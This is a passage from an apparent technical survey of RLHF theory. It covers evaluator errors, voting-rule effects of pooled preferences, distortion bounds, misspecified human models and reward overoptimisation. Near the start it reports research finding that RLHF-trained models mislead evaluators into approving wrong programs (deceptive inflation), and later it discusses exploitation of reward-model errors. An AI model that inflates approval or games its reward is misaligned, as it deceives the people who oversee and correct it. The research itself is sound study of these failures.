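Lang and colleagues' identity helps interpret these results. If a correct output has a return of 1, a wrong one has a return of 0, and each verdict is treated as the evaluator's estimate of that return, then J_obs is the approval rate and J is the share of correct outputs. The error rate is Ē⁺ + Ē⁻, and the gap between approval and correctness is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and the gap rose by almost as much, so nearly all of the change was in overestimation (Ē⁺). The trained model therefore meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF. The theorem compares the trained policy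 with the best possible one, so this result doesn't confirm it.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reward, 76% with the second and 90% with the third, so a few careless evaluators can't explain the increase. The programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), however. People tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

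The experiment provides less evidence about whether time limits are a cause. The hurried evaluators whose errors Wen and colleagues measured did not supply any of the rewards, and the people behind the first reward had no time limit. The results show that a model trained on one source of approval can become harder for other people to judge, but Wen and colleagues did not vary those people's time or expertise. Both models were also small (7 billion parameters), and the evaluators judged only whether an output was correct.

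Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which made them more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The problem seems to come from rewards that only approximate correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

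## When evaluators want different things

Evaluators may see everything, understand it and follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and still want different things. RLHF pools their comparisons and fits one reward to them, as if a single person had made every choice. The fit works as a voting rule, although developers rarely choose it for that purpose. It can favour one response even when most people prefer another, and the winner can depend on which other responses are in the data.

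### Why the group does not follow the rule

Suppose three clips show the table robot wiping four patches, two patches and none. Half the evaluators value each patch at 1, and the other half don't care about patches. Everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Those who care choose four patches over two 88% of the time and the rest choose at random, so the group chooses four over two 69% of the time, and two over none equally often.

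Each of these choices has log-odds of 0.80. If the group followed the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of choosing four patches over none would be 1.60, a probability of 83%. The group actually chooses four patches 74% of the time, halfway between the 98% for evaluators who care and the 50% for those who don't.

The log-odds don't add because the choice probability is a nonlinear function of the gap in return. The average of several people's choice probabilities therefore differs from the choice probability at their average gap. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't, in general, represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry evaluators.

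### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data has "hidden context", the usual fit learns a reward that ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity. An option's Borda score is the sum of the shares of comparisons it wins against each other option.

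The proof uses the slope of the loss, which for each comparison is the predicted choice probability minus the actual one. At the best fit, these differences sum to zero for each option, so its predicted win rates add up to its Borda score. If we also count each option as beating itself half the time, the same increasing function gives every option's predicted total from its reward. An option with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher learned reward.

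The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any value. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody makes mistakes.

| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda score |
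|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Y wins, although 60% of people prefer X to Y. The best fit puts Y's reward 0.31 above X's, which wrongly predicts that 58% of people prefer Y to X. If the developer drops Z, X wins with a score of 0.6 to Y's 0.4.

A majority can be wrong about what is best overall if the minority cares much more, so we also need each person's utility for each response ("utility" is this literature's term for return). Suppose the majority values X at 1, Y at 0.2 and Z at 0, and the minority values Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0. The average utility is 0.60 for X, 0.52 for Y and 0.20 for Z, so X is also best by this standard. But if the majority valued Y at 0.9 instead, Y's average would be 0.94, and Borda count would have been right to choose Y. The evaluators make the same choices in both cases, so we can't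 tell from their comparisons which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of an AI assistant that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

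Disagreement is less harmful when it is equally large for every response. If people's utilities for each response vary independently around its average, with the same spread and shape, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility under a mild further condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because utilities for the grant information vary far more than utilities for the other content.

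Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like X best claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's score would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, Z's would rise to 1.0, and X would win.

### How the other responses affect the winner

Both groups in the example rank Z immediately below Y, as they might if Z were a slightly worse copy of Y. Adding Z to the data is enough to make Y beat X. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) points out that language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses. Freedman proposes fitting a separate reward model to each person and having a "jury" of these models choose among candidate responses under an explicit voting rule, which people could inspect and change. Freedman's simulations mainly use instant-runoff voting, because adding a near-duplicate doesn't change its outcome.

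The winner also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. When a developer draws responses in unequal proportions, each response's Borda score becomes its average win rate against a response drawn in those proportions. In the example, Y wins only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equally large groups of Boltzmann evaluators in which raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. More data can't correct this, because the reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

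They also show that Borda count can favour a compromise that few people want much. Suppose a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the other two at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1.00 against 1.33 for each of the others. But at β = 1, evaluators choose it over each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest Borda score.

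### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each response. The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers response A to response B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's. Another version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores.

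The spread of the scores can reveal hidden context. One measure of this over a whole dataset is r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' mean scores. The rest comes from variation within each response's distribution, so a low r² suggests that something outside the text affects the choices.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where evaluators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The method detected the mixture without any label showing which standard the evaluators had used.

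The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The rate was 13.4% when they used the version with a fixed set of scores and scored each response by the first percentile of its distribution. That method's accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested the reward models only on existing responses and did not train chatbots with them.

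A wide distribution doesn't show whether it came from groups with opposing values, one group making random errors, or evaluators who read the instructions differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with wide distributions to find the cause. The method also draws the scores for two responses independently, although the same person judges both, so it can't represent a group that likes both responses more than everyone else does.

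### How much average utility RLHF can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and about a fifth of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for A and the majority's weak preference against it cancel out, so every pair of responses splits evenly. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08. No method can identify A, since the data would look the same if any other response took its place. In the worst case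 of this kind, the best response is better by a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. With unlimited data, Nash learning from human feedback never does worse than this. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Suppose β is 10 and 999 people in 1,000 value response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The remaining person values B at 1 and the others at 0. C appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as A or B, so the fitted rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how they compare with C. Both almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because one person in 1,000 prefers it. RLHF therefore gives B a higher reward than A, although 73% of people would choose A over B.

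This error would be harmless if the policy could produce C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and essentially never writes C, so the limit on divergence from it rules C out. The trained policy then writes B, which has an average utility of 0.001, instead of A, which has an average utility of 0.1. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially with β in constructions like this one.

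Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. This doesn't contradict the paper by Gölz and colleagues, which shares an author (Haghtalab) and left open what happens when the two distributions match. Oko and colleagues answer that question for RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how large the learned rewards can be. In the table, B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy.

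| Setting | Worst-case distortion for large β |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 |
| RLHF, no limit on divergence | At least about β, at most of order β² |
| RLHF, limited divergence and mismatched data | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF with clipped rewards, mismatched data | About βB, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for a representative range of penalties |
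| RLHF with clipped rewards, matched data | Of order β |

The example above depends on an extreme mismatch. If the trained policy wrote C even 1% of the time, average utility would rise about tenfold. In the textbook procedure, evaluators compare responses written by the reference policy itself. This is close to the matched case, so Oko and colleagues' result is reassuring for standard RLHF on fresh comparisons, provided the reward model's scores stay within limits. A developer who reuses a reward model trained on other models' responses, as the Rufus-Air recipe does, may have a larger mismatch. Both papers give worst-case losses rather than typical ones, and even in the matched case the worst loss grows in proportion to β.

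Both papers compare the trained policy with the best single policy for everybody. A model with some information about its users can give different people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves the same worst-case factor for every group in a chosen list at once, even if the groups overlap. It needs one comparison per person, and the loss nearly disappears for a group whose members almost all share a favourite. In tests on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The algorithm requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and the theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

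### One label per pair

RLHF can rank a response first even when most people prefer another. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it still works so well because of how developers collect labels. To save money, developers usually ask only one person about each pair, which makes every win rate in the data 0% or 100%. If every pair is labelled, each by exactly one person, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest learned reward. If those labels also form a consistent ranking, the learned rewards reproduce it.

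The theorem is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is a single person's label. Suppose a different evaluator, drawn at random, labels each pair in the X, Y, Z example. Y always beats Z. X beats both others and comes first with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Y beats X and comes first with probability 40%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. The learned reward follows the labels it was fitted to, but those labels may not reflect what most people want. A reward model also learns from similar pairs in other prompts, labelled by different people, so in practice it may average over people again.

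When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The learned reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. X beats two responses, Y beats one and Z beats none, so X ranks first. But this method ignores the size of each majority, and it would give the low-income students in the Pell Grant example no influence.

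### Written guidelines

A developer can also try to reduce disagreement before collecting data by giving all evaluators the same written guidelines. For example, Google's handbook for the people who rate its search results is about 200 pages long.

Guidelines help most when they settle what evaluators would otherwise disagree about, such as whether a refusal is better than a risky answer, and less when they leave room for interpretation. Developers can also create disagreement by merging data collected under two standards, as happened with HH-RLHF. Guidelines can't remove differences between users. Even if evaluators all agreed to rate the Pell Grant information as unhelpful to the average student, their agreement wouldn't help the students who need it.

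### Error or legitimate variety

If 70% of evaluators choose one response over another, the other 30% may have made a mistake or may want something else. Developers use the same formula for comparisons with no correct answer, such as the goldfish poems, and for comparisons of answers to factual questions. If the 30% made a mistake, the model should always give the better response. If they have different but legitimate preferences, a developer might want the model to give the less popular response 30% of the time.

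Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue for this second goal, which they call preference matching. Without a penalty, a policy that maximises the reward always gives the response that 51% of people prefer and never the one that 49% prefer. They illustrate why proportions matter with a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

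The usual penalty for leaving the reference policy produces a mixture of responses, but the proportions generally don't match people's choices. When β and λ are both 1, they match only if the reference policy gives every response equally often. Suppose 70% of people prefer a recommendation of coffee and 30% prefer tea. If the reference policy recommends coffee 90% of the time, the optimal policy under the penalty recommends it 95% of the time. A smaller λ moves that figure closer to 100%.

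Xiao, Li and colleagues remove the reference policy's influence by replacing the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving response y. The average bonus is the policy's entropy. The best policy therefore gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), by the same argument that derived the Boltzmann rule from maximum entropy. For coffee, this is 70% regardless of the reference policy. In their experiments with two small language models, the divergence between the policy and the distribution implied by the reward model was 29% and 41% lower than with standard RLHF. This measures agreement with the reward model, which may differ from people's actual preferences.

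Matching pleases fewer users than always giving the majority's preferred answer. If the model can't tell coffee drinkers from tea drinkers, always recommending coffee suits 70% of them, whereas recommending coffee to a random 70% of users and tea to the rest suits 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching makes more sense when the model's answers have to represent a population, as in the restaurant example, or when variety is valuable for its own sake.

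When people want different things, there is often no distribution to match. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proves that one exists only if a single Bradley-Terry model fits the whole group's choices. In the X, Y, Z example, everyone prefers Y to Z, so the model should never produce Z. But 40% of people prefer Z to X, so it should produce Z two-thirds as often as X. Both can hold only if the model always produces Y, yet 60% of people prefer X to Y, so it should produce X more often than Y.

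Asking evaluators the same question more than once can help separate random errors from settled disagreement. But a settled answer can still be wrong, as when many people hold the same misconception, so the developer also has to judge whether the minority is mistaken. Methods that estimate each evaluator's reliability from agreement with the others can treat a consistent minority as unreliable by default.

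## How much an error in the human model changes the learned objective

Suppose the table robot's work can end in a good outcome with a return of 1, a safe outcome with a return of 0, in which the robot does nothing, or a disaster with a return of −10. Evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 in 90% of comparisons and answer at random in the other 10%, the lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The learner fits the plain Boltzmann rule, which has no term for lapses, to unlimited comparisons, with equal numbers for each pair.

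| Pair | True gap in return | Evaluators choose the better outcome | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and safe | 1 | 70.8% | 0.80 |
| Safe and disaster | 10 | 95.0% | 2.61 |
| Good and disaster | 11 | 95.0% | 3.41 |

The learned reward puts the three outcomes in the right order. But suppose wiping quickly leads to the good outcome 80% of the time and to a disaster 20% of the time. The true expected return of wiping quickly is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the robot should do nothing. Under the learned reward, the expected return is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 2.61 = 0.12, which is better than doing nothing, so the trained robot wipes quickly. Quick wiping is worthwhile under the intended reward only if it causes disasters less than 9% of the time, but the learned reward raises this limit to 23%.

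Even if the disaster's return were −1,000, evaluators would still choose the safe outcome 95% of the time, and the learned gap would still be about 2.6. Quick wiping would then have a true return of −199 and a learned return of 0.12. Even a learner that knew the lapse rate exactly would need more than 100 million comparisons of this pair to tell a return of −10 from a much lower one, because the choice rates would be 94.996% and 95.000%.

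The same error affects a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. Suppose λ = 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to give each of three replies with these returns. The model would give the disastrous reply about once in 82,000 times after training on the intended reward, but about once in 45 times after training on the learned reward.

### Errors near certainty

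Making 10% of the answers random shrank the gap of 1 by a fifth and the gap of 10 by three quarters. The effects differ because choice rates are converted into log-odds. A small error in a choice rate p changes the log-odds by roughly the error divided by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 100%. The table shows what happens when evaluators choose the better option one percentage point less often than the Boltzmann rule predicts.

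| Rate under the rule | Log-odds | Log-odds after losing one point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 | −0.11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.89 | −0.70 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.50 | −2.41 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 4.59 | −4.63 |

The learner's estimates of differences in reward are least reliable for the comparisons people find easiest. A human model can therefore predict nearly every choice well and still lead the learner to greatly underestimate how bad the worst outcomes are.

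### Which errors a learner can survive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses the general problem for learners that infer a reward from demonstrations. Let R* be the intended reward and g the true human model, so the learner observes the behaviour g(R*). The learner assumes a different model f and infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). The assumed model is robust to this error if R̂ is equivalent to R* for every possible R*. The definition also requires that the learner would infer a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct, and that f can produce every behaviour that g can.

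Two reward functions are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model of the demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: takes only the best actions | None | None |
| Boltzmann: takes actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*) | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
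| Maximum causal entropy: maximises return plus a bonus for unpredictable actions | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The optimality model is fragile because the learner infers that the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones, and a single mistake by the demonstrator makes that false. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error when the goal is only to find an optimal policy, because the learner then only has to identify the most frequent action in each state. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong β.

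None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor, even by the weaker standard. Suppose a detour gives a reward of −905 now and 1,000 one step later, and the alternative is worth 0. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.91 values the detour at −905 + 910 = 5 and usually takes it. A learner that assumes 0.90 could instead infer rewards of 905 now and −1,000 one step later, which also make the detour worth 905 − 900 = 5. At the demonstrator's discount factor, those inferred rewards make the detour worth −5.

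Errors about the environment's dynamics are just as harmful. Demonstrations show only an action's average reward across its possible outcomes. A learner that has the wrong probabilities for those outcomes can therefore infer a reward that penalises an action the demonstrator wants.

### How far off the learned reward can be

A yes-or-no definition of equivalence can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore repeat the analysis with a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would not work, because a reward of 0.001 for each wiped patch is numerically very close to a reward of −0.001 but ranks all policies in the opposite order.

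The measure first removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping. It then rescales what is left to a length of 1 and takes half the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all policies identically have a distance of 0, two that rank them in opposite orders have a distance of 1, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.5. If the distance is small, following the learned reward can lose only a small share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies, but if it is large, some policy favoured by the learned reward loses a lot.

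By this measure, a wrong β still does no harm. But any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in behaviour in general. However closely the demonstrator's behaviour matches the model's predictions, the learner could confuse some pair of nearly opposite rewards.

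The proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent between outcomes. Their behaviour is almost random, so a tiny change can make a slight preference look like its opposite. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a tiny part that affects how policies rank.

This is a worst-case result, and the measure may make the error look worse than it is in practice. The measure rescales every reward to the same length, so a reversed preference counts as a total failure even if the demonstrator would barely notice the difference. The discount example also needed two rewards of about 1,000 that almost cancelled out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample is enough to violate their definition, and that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some counterexamples. The difficulty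 is doing this without excluding the intended reward.

### What carries over to comparisons

These theorems are about demonstrations, but the framework in Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper applies to anything that can be calculated from a reward, including a table of choice probabilities, so we can use it to work out which errors are safe in RLHF.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model of comparisons is robust exactly when evaluators choose as Boltzmann-rational people would under some reward that ranks all policies correctly. The model is therefore robust to a wrong β, provided it is the same for every pair. It is also robust when evaluators ignore luck and credit each action with its average result, because that leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. It is generally not robust when evaluators give a bonus for confident answers, because the reward that includes the bonus can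 rank policies differently.

Random lapses fail for another reason. In the opening example, the log-odds are 0.89 for good over safe and 2.94 for safe over disaster, so the log-odds for good over disaster should be 3.83, but they are actually 2.94. No reward reproduces all three, so the learner's best fit is a compromise, and the theorems don't establish how good it will be.

The reassuring result about optimal policies doesn't carry over either. For every pair in the opening example, evaluators choose the better outcome most of the time, yet the trained robot adopts the wrong policy. A demonstrator deciding whether to wipe quickly weighs the risk of a disaster, and the decision reflects that judgement. Evaluators only compare finished clips, so the learner has to weigh the risk itself, using estimates of the gaps between outcomes that may be poor.

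Comparisons avoid some of the problems with demonstrations. Evaluators who add up the rewards in a finished clip don't need to know how likely each event was, so an error about the dynamics can't distort the fit. Such an error does matter if they judge by regret, because regret depends on what the robot could have achieved. A wrong discount factor can still distort the fit when evaluators compare complete trajectories. Reward models that give a single score to a whole reply don't involve a discount factor or dynamics, so neither error can arise. Comparisons also rule out mistakes about which options the person was choosing from. Skalse and Abate note that these mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic.

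### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case of their own. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a true demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model in every state and whose most likely actions are the ones demonstrated. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible.

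The construction adds probability in extremely narrow bands around the recorded actions, but only under certain rewards. The bands are too narrow to change the demonstrator's overall behaviour much. A learner that modelled the bands would treat the recorded actions as strong evidence for those rewards, but a learner using the assumed model misses that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset.

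They then prove a bound under a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

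(2/c) × (average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and assumed behaviour)

where the average covers the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better human models pays off. For demonstrators with a wrong idea of the dynamics or an unusual discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence itself grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake.

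Hong and colleagues' result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that any error in the discount factor can be disastrous, but the two analyses make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, and they measure error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that uniqueness fails in most real problems and that this distance is a poor guide to which policies a reward favours. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so they don't try to bound the performance of the trained policy.

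The bound is little help against lapses. For a Boltzmann-rational evaluator with β = 1, the curve for a comparison has curvature p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10, so the bound becomes very loose when one option is far better. An evaluator who sometimes answers at random violates the condition, because the probability of choosing the disaster levels off at 5% as the disaster gets worse, and the curve bends upwards where it levels off.

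Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that, in simple settings, small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. This held in three small grid worlds, where a simulated demonstrator either underestimated how often the agent slipped or gave too little weight to later rewards. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. The inferred reward improved as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

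In each of these experiments, the learner had to infer one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model for text has millions or billions of parameters, so an error in the human model can affect the reward in many more ways. In the Lunar Lander test, the imitation policy was also the true demonstrator, so the best available human model was exactly right, whereas nobody has a model of real evaluators that is this accurate.

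### Irrationality that helps

A demonstrator's bias can help the learner infer the reward if the learner models the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with many biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and loss aversion. They produced each bias by changing one part of the calculation that a rational agent would use to plan. They gave the learner the correct model of each bias and measured how much probability the learner assigned to the true reward.

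Chan and colleagues tested several biases in 20 small random environments. All except one based on prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, improved inference at some strength compared with perfect rationality. Their driving example shows how this can happen. A rational driver merges into traffic in the same way whether or not they like to go fast, so the manoeuvre reveals nothing about their preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. RLHF relies on the same principle when it infers the size of a preference from evaluators' mistakes.

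The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, it became confident in the wrong reward, and its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise. This suggests that developers could benefit from knowing their evaluators' main biases, even without measuring each one precisely. But the researchers chose the biases, all of which affect how people act rather than how they compare clips.

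### Simulated evaluators

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested comparisons directly in *B-Pref*. They trained simulated robots on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, using answers from six kinds of simulated evaluator.

| Evaluator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
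| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

B-Pref tested two algorithms with several simulated evaluators. Both did fairly well with an oracle that always answered correctly and with evaluators that skipped pairs or reported ties. They often did poorly with an evaluator that answered stochastically and with one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The latter is quite unreliable, since its error rate is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time.

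These results reflect noise more than misspecification. The algorithms assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, which described the stochastic evaluator exactly and the oracle incorrectly, yet they did better with the oracle. The stochastic evaluator's answers would have revealed the reward given unlimited comparisons, but with a limited number, the oracle's noiseless answers were more useful. A correct human model therefore doesn't guarantee good training with a realistic number of comparisons.

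Lee and colleagues used label smoothing, which treats each answer as 95% certain instead of 100%, to protect the algorithm from mistakes, but it made little difference. Smoothing resembles the adjustment for lapses that Christiano and colleagues used, but it has nearly the opposite effect on large gaps. It limits the learned gap to 2.94 even if evaluators always choose the better clip, whereas the adjustment for lapses lets the gap grow even if they choose it only 95% of the time. Smoothing may steady the training, but it would further understate how bad the disaster in the opening example is.

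The benchmark would probably not have detected that problem anyway. Its tasks frequently reward gradual progress, so a policy can score well without accounting for how much worse a rare disaster is than an ordinary failure.

### Why optimisation magnifies errors

Training favours behaviour with a high learned reward, including behaviour that the reward model overrates. The effect is easy to see in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n replies and returns the one with the highest score.

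Suppose the true values of ordinary replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these replies perfectly. One reply in 1,000 contains an odd phrase and gets a score of 10, although its true value is 0. The average error over all replies is only 0.01.

| Replies sampled | Chance that one has the phrase | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
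|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The score keeps rising while the true value peaks and then falls back to where it started, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have needed a huge number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against those. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score for best-of-n sampling closely followed the formula

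gold score = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaced d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. In their experiments, a penalty on divergence worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

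Neither fatigue nor a confident tone affected the gold model's labels, so they were more consistent than human labels would be. Overoptimisation still occurred because the smaller models had learned the gold reward imperfectly. Errors in the human model add to this problem.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar declines in direct preference optimization and related methods. The problem still affected developers in 2026, when the early version of Reflection's Beam recipe peaked and then collapsed.

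Optimisation does more harm when large errors are more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if very large errors are sufficiently rare, relaxing the penalty on divergence still leads to better replies. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward without being any better than the starting model. The open reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but other reward models may not.

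### Low training error and high regret

Making the reward model very accurate before training begins may not be enough to avoid these problems. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently small average error on the data guarantees a good policy if the data include every possible behaviour. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic datasets for which the reward model meets that level and the trained policy is still bad.

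An average gives little weight to rare behaviour. If the average error is ε and a reply makes up a share q of the data, the error on that reply can be as large as ε/q. With an average error of 0.01, the reward model could overrate a one-in-a-million reply by 10,000. The guarantee therefore requires the average error to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest reply, which is impractical for a language model because it can write so many different replies.

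Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a worthless reply has probability q under the reference policy and the reward model overrates it by r, while every other reply has a learned reward of 0. The trained policy gives the worthless reply half the time when

r = λ log[(1 − q)/q]

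For q of one in a million and λ = 1, the error needed to promote the reply is 13.8. If the evaluators' data came from the same reference policy, that error on this one reply would add only 0.000014 to the average error. A rarer reply needs a larger error, but the needed error grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as q falls.

A held-out test drawn from the same data has the same weakness, because it too would almost never include the worthless reply. To find such errors, a developer has to collect new judgements of the trained policy's replies. If the evaluators overrate those replies, the new judgements will contain the same mistake.

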